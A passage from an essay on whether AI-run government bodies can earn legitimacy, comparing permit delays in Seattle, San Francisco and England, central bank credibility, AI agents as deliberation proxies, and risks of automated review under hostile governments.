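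Niu describes how influence can also move inside a government whose formal powers stay the same. To get orders to their commanders quickly, emperors in Tang dynasty China began sending them through palace eunuchs instead of the slow civil service. The eunuchs started as messengers and came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems he thought were urgent. They gained this influence without anyone having to believe they had a right to rule. A minister who reads only an AI system's summaries and signs its drafts may be in much the same position as the emperor, and she may have chosen to work this way because it saves time.

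These accounts and the argument from allegiance could apply at different stages, though they seem to conflict because a government that can manage without willing citizens has little reason to earn their allegiance. While the state still depended on people, good performance might persuade them to accept AI systems in the tax office, the courts and the police. Once the systems were running all three, the state would depend on people much less, and their approval would matter less. Nobody has shown that this will happen, and AI-run bodies would first have to win much more acceptance than they have today. If it did happen, withdrawing allegiance would have the most effect in the early years, when the results were good and few people had any reason to do it.

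## Whether human-governed institutions can match the results

A government that wants to keep its citizens' allegiance could try to work faster. The prediction that people will prefer AI-run bodies assumes that human-governed ones stay slow, and whether they do depends on what makes them slow. Some of the time a decision takes is spent in queues, when nobody is working on it, and some on paperwork, such as checking forms and correcting plans. The rest is spent on the procedure itself, which consists of notice, hearings, debate and appeals. AI can cut queues and paperwork without taking anything away from the public, but cutting the procedure may give people less say.

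### Where the days go

The San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst's *Post-Entitlement Permitting in San Francisco* (2026) found that building permits for new housing took a median of 280 days, including some time spent on earlier planning approvals. For applications filed from 2024 onwards, the median was 114 days, though this excludes slower applications that were still pending.

Reviewers seem to account for little of the 114 days. Across all building permits, city staff took a median of 15 days for a first review and three days for each resubmission. At that pace, an application that needed the usual three rounds would spend 21 days with reviewers. The comparison is rough, because the figures cover different permits and a median doesn't show how long the slowest department took. But it suggests that most of the time passes while applicants redraw their plans, or while one department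 waits to start until the others have finished. Officials also interpret the same requirement differently, and nobody is responsible for moving an application along.

An AI system that read plans ten times faster would leave most of these delays in place. A better checklist might help more, since the city had no single list of what an application must contain.

### A permit in Seattle

Seattle has tested software meant to prevent repeat rounds of plan review. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes a scheme in which applicants would run their plans through an AI tool and fix the errors it found before submitting them. City staff would still review the plans and decide. Each round takes about a month, so avoiding one saves far more time than speeding one up.

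Suppose a builder plans townhouses that need both a construction permit and a land-use decision that neighbours can appeal. The table combines the pilot's median times with the public steps in the City of Seattle's *How to Get a Land Use Permit*, as if each step began when the one before it ended.

| Step | Kind of delay | Days now | Days with AI pre-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that the application is complete | Mostly paperwork | 54.5 | 8 |
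| Reviewing the design against the codes | Paperwork and queues | 161 | 117 |
| Public comment | Procedure | 14 | 14 |
| Time allowed for filing an appeal | Procedure | 14 | 14 |
| Examiner's decision after an appeal hearing | Procedure | 14 | 14 |
| **Total** | | **257.5** | **167** |

An AI-run office that allowed no comments or appeals could check the plans and issue the permit in one day, 166 days sooner than the city with its AI pre-check. The public's right to object accounts for only 42 of those days. Ordinary administration accounts for the other 124, and the city could keep improving it without taking away anyone's rights.

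The process could take less than 42 days, because comments can come in while staff review the plans, and the examiner is needed only if somebody appeals. It could also take longer, since an appeal means waiting for a hearing date. Many projects skip some of these steps. In Seattle, for example, people can't request a public meeting about a construction permit, according to the city's *Comment on a Project*.

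Washington State's permit deadlines also suggest how much time public participation adds. According to MRSC's *Land Use Permit Review Process*, a local government normally has 65 days to decide on a complete application that needs no public notice, 100 days if it needs notice, and 170 if it also needs a hearing. Some of that time is a legal minimum that only legislators, not better software, can shorten. For example, the state requires at least 14 days for comments, which gives a neighbour who is away for a week time to come home and read the notice.

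The 167-day total is also optimistic. It assumes the software checks everything at the first stage, applicants fix every error it finds, and this saves a whole round of design review. With the checks the pilot actually ran, the total would be 217 days. Both totals are projections, because the city tested the tool on existing applications rather than letting applicants use it. In 29 past cases, the software found 48 of the 55 problems it was set up to look for, but staff had also rejected applications for 35 other reasons.

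Some rules are hard to automate because officials sensibly make exceptions to them. The software required land surveys for four projects that staff had exempted. One was on a steep site, but all the work was inside an existing basement, so surveying the slope would have been pointless.

Honolulu has more experience with the same tool. The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP to Require CivCheck for Eligible Residential Projects Beginning Sept. 1* reports that applicants who used it saved an average of 40.5 days. They may have been better organised than others, so the saving could shrink now that the city requires the tool for all eligible projects. New technology can also make service worse for a while. Newsday reports that during Honolulu's switch to a separate new permit system, the department suspended counter service to clear a six-week backlog.

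In June 2026 the government announced a prototype AI tool meant to cut the average decision time for home improvements in England, such as loft conversions, from eight weeks to four (*AI tool to slash planning decision times*). The tool gives planning officers an initial assessment, and they make the decision. Google DeepMind, which helped build it, reports that it cut assessment times by up to 58% (Larter and Thacker, 2026, *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*). The 58% figure is a best case, and assessment is only part of the wait.

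Councils in England normally have to give neighbours 21 days to comment, so a four-week target leaves one week for everything else. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), a post from the ministry responsible, gives near-instant processing of routine cases as the long-term goal. The government can't reach that goal with better software alone, because it would also have to let people build some extensions before their neighbours had a chance to object.

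### How far governments have adopted AI

These projects are still unusual. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI that 41 US federal agencies reported for 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Where agencies reported a project's stage, nearly 60% were pilots or earlier. The count is crude because it gives equal weight to a tool that helps three people write emails and a system that screens every benefit claim. Clearer reporting rules explain some of the growth.

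Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact, meaning that AI is the main basis for an outcome. They must report how they test and monitor such systems and how people can appeal, but some of the required information about safeguards was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation. Faster adoption may therefore improve results while making throughput legitimacy worse.

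Few of the obstacles Brookings describes have anything to do with giving the public a say. Agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the financial year begins, so they must guess what AI will be able to do by then. They pay technical staff less than companies do and take a long time to hire them. Cuts to the federal workforce in 2025 made staffing harder, because recently hired AI specialists were among the easiest people to dismiss. Managers also have more to lose from a failed experiment than to gain from a successful one.

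Gallup nevertheless found that federal and state workers had rapidly taken up AI over two years, although the public sector still lagged behind the leading private industries.

### Whether a slow state loses power

Slow adoption of AI could weaken the state even if nobody's allegiance changes. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob 2025, published by the research organisation Forethought) argues that the US government is falling behind private companies in using AI and will probably fall further behind. Companies that use AI well earn money and learn to use it better, while agencies still face the same hiring and purchasing rules. If AI also improves faster and faster, a two-year lag will matter more each year.

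Vaintrob expects this gap to shift power. Companies could use their profits and AI-assisted lobbying to gain political influence. Regulators without the skills to check a company's claims about its AI would in effect leave the company to regulate itself. Within the government, power could shift to agencies that can handle more work, because they tend to receive more responsibility. A government that puts off adopting AI may rush into it after a crisis, when it has less time for testing and fewer suppliers to choose from.

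In the online discussion of *The AI Adoption Gap*, a reader named Michael replied that adoption could itself weaken the state, because officials who depend on AI companies' products will be reluctant to restrict those companies. He thought the US lacked good AI regulation because politicians were unwilling to regulate, not because they were incompetent, and he pointed out that a more capable government may use its capabilities against its own people. He also wanted evidence that gradual adoption is safer.

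Vaintrob agreed that dependence was a danger but expected it to be worse if the government had no expertise of its own or relied on a single supplier. She thought good regulation needed both willingness and competence. She remained confident that gradual adoption was safer but offered no new evidence.

The federal figures partly support Michael's worry. Among systems whose developers Brookings could identify, contractors had worked on 72% of those in full use and about half of those not yet deployed. Agencies seem able to build prototypes but need companies to turn them into working services. Vaintrob's answer therefore depends on governments hiring people who can test and replace what they buy. Without them, an agency that buys an excellent system may match a private rival's results but give up much of its control.

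### Central banks and the inflation of 2021–23

Central banks are the main precedent for authority that rests largely on results. Their unelected officials set interest rates that can add hundreds of pounds a month to a family's mortgage payments. But in most democracies, a legislature gave the banks this power and can take it back.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed conditions for such delegation in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). Legislators must be able to state a goal clearly enough to check whether the body is meeting it, and the public's preferences about that goal should be fairly stable. The body's tools should be likely to work, and there should be outside experts who can judge its performance. The body shouldn't have to make major choices about values or about who gains and who loses, and legislators need to be able to supervise it.

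Tucker's central condition for giving a body independence is that elected politicians would have trouble sticking to the goal themselves. For example, a government facing an election may be tempted to cut interest rates and let prices rise later. Expertise alone doesn't justify independence, because politicians can take expert advice and still make the decision.

This test is demanding. An AI-run planning department would fail it, because someone has to decide whether new homes matter more than a neighbour's daylight. An AI-run office that calculated benefits under detailed rules would do better, especially if ministers were tempted to speed up payments in marginal constituencies before an election. If the AI system were more accurate than caseworkers, that would justify using it, but wouldn't by itself justify putting it beyond a minister's control.

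The inflation of 2021 to 2023 tested the public support central banks had built up. In Britain, inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, against a target of 2%. In the Bank of England's regular survey, people satisfied with the Bank had outnumbered the dissatisfied in every round from 1999 until 2022. By August 2023, the dissatisfied outnumbered the satisfied by 21 percentage points. In the United States, the share of adults with confidence in Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, fell from 58% in 2020 to 36% in 2023.

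Two years of high inflation lowered the Bank of England's ratings, even though rising energy prices caused much of it and inflation had been mostly low for more than two decades before. But people can be dissatisfied with the Bank without denying its right to set interest rates. No major British party campaigned in the 2024 election to give that power back to ministers.

In New Zealand, parliament removed the central bank's employment goal in 2023 so that the bank would concentrate on prices. Australia's government commissioned a review of its central bank, replaced the governor when his term ended and later gave control of interest rates to a new specialist board. The banks' legal mandates allowed them to keep working while they were unpopular and gave elected politicians a way to correct them. An AI-run body whose authority rested only on its record would have had neither advantage.

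### Sending an AI agent to the meeting

Debate is harder to speed up than paperwork, because people need time to read, listen and change their minds. One proposal is to let AI do much of the debating. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that interview people and then represent them in a discussion with other agents. Another AI system writes the policy and revises it as the agents argue. In principle, agents could represent one person in hundreds of discussions that she wouldn't have time to attend.

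In the main experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. They joined a discussion themselves, sent an agent, and gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from questionnaires participants filled in after each process. When participants compared all three processes at the end, the agents closed only a little over half of the gap. Direct participation also meant joining a discussion with four AI agents, and some people struggled to keep up. Participants split evenly when asked to compare sending an agent with a discussion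 among humans, which none of them had tried in the study.

In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents moved the budget closer to what their users wanted if the users told them to write more, cooperate less or demand specific figures. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on one particular model, Claude Opus 5. Someone who knew this could get more than her share, which she couldn't do with an equal vote. Limits on how much each agent may say would help, but Anthis and colleagues haven't tested them.

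In the Seattle example, a neighbour's agent could read the notice and file an objection within a minute, but the neighbour may still need the 14-day comment period to consider new offers. Suppose the builder offers to lower the roof if she accepts a smaller garden between them. If the interview never covered this, her agent has to guess her answer. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that deliberation produces new solutions as well as combining what people already know. An agent could suggest such a solution quickly, but the neighbour would still need time to decide whether to accept it.

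Participants who sent an agent reconsidered almost as much as those who joined in themselves, changing their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points compared with 15.4. But the budgets were imaginary, so nobody had to live with an outcome their agent had agreed to. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that losers would accept the result, though it is good evidence that agents can improve on consulting people through a single AI system.

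### What a hostile government would inherit

A government that becomes as fast as an AI-run body creates a risk if it later loses power. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that the changes that make AI usable in public offices can also help a later government abuse them. Because a language model's judgements are uncertain, officials need standard tests, thresholds and records to determine which decisions pass review and which ones someone must examine. These make ordinary abuses easier to catch, but they also let people inside the government learn exactly what will pass.

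A new mayor might want to stop a newspaper that criticizes her from expanding its offices. In a traditional planning department, she would have to persuade several officials to find a pretext, and one of them might refuse or call a reporter. In an automated department, her staff could keep rewriting the grounds for refusal until the system accepted them, then use the same wording against other opponents.

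Peterson's model has a simple search process at its core. If each attempt has probability *p* of passing review, doing serious damage and lasting long enough to matter, and a government makes *M* attempts at each of *N* decision points, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*M* × *N*)

With invented figures of *p* = 0.1% and 10 attempts at each of 50 decision points, the chance is about 39%. If more standardised review doubles *p* by making it easier to learn what passes, the chance rises to 63%. Limiting the government to two attempts at each point would then cut it to 18%.

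In the model, standardisation can help at first, mainly by exposing blatant abuses. Once it has caught most of those, further standardisation adds less protection but still helps insiders learn what passes. Peterson also expects the danger to outlast the pressure that created it, because later governments will find it costly to rebuild systems that public services depend on.

This argument is theoretical and has no data on real governments, and its results depend on how much ambiguity remains. Peterson accepts that clearer rules might cancel the effect by removing some of the ambiguities that a hostile government would exploit. Human officials are also an unreliable safeguard, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed.

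Even so, the argument is a problem for cities like Seattle. The pilot report recommends clarifying the city's requirements so that software can apply them, which would also help builders and meet Abiri's demand for rules that ordinary people can understand. Peterson would keep the records that let outsiders check decisions, but limit how many versions of a decision politicians can test. He would also separate the people who review decisions from those who carry them out, and make it possible to reverse abuses quickly. Some of these safeguards would slow the city down again. It could accept a few extra days if it had already saved months on paperwork, but an office that promised instant decisions would find the delay harder to accept.
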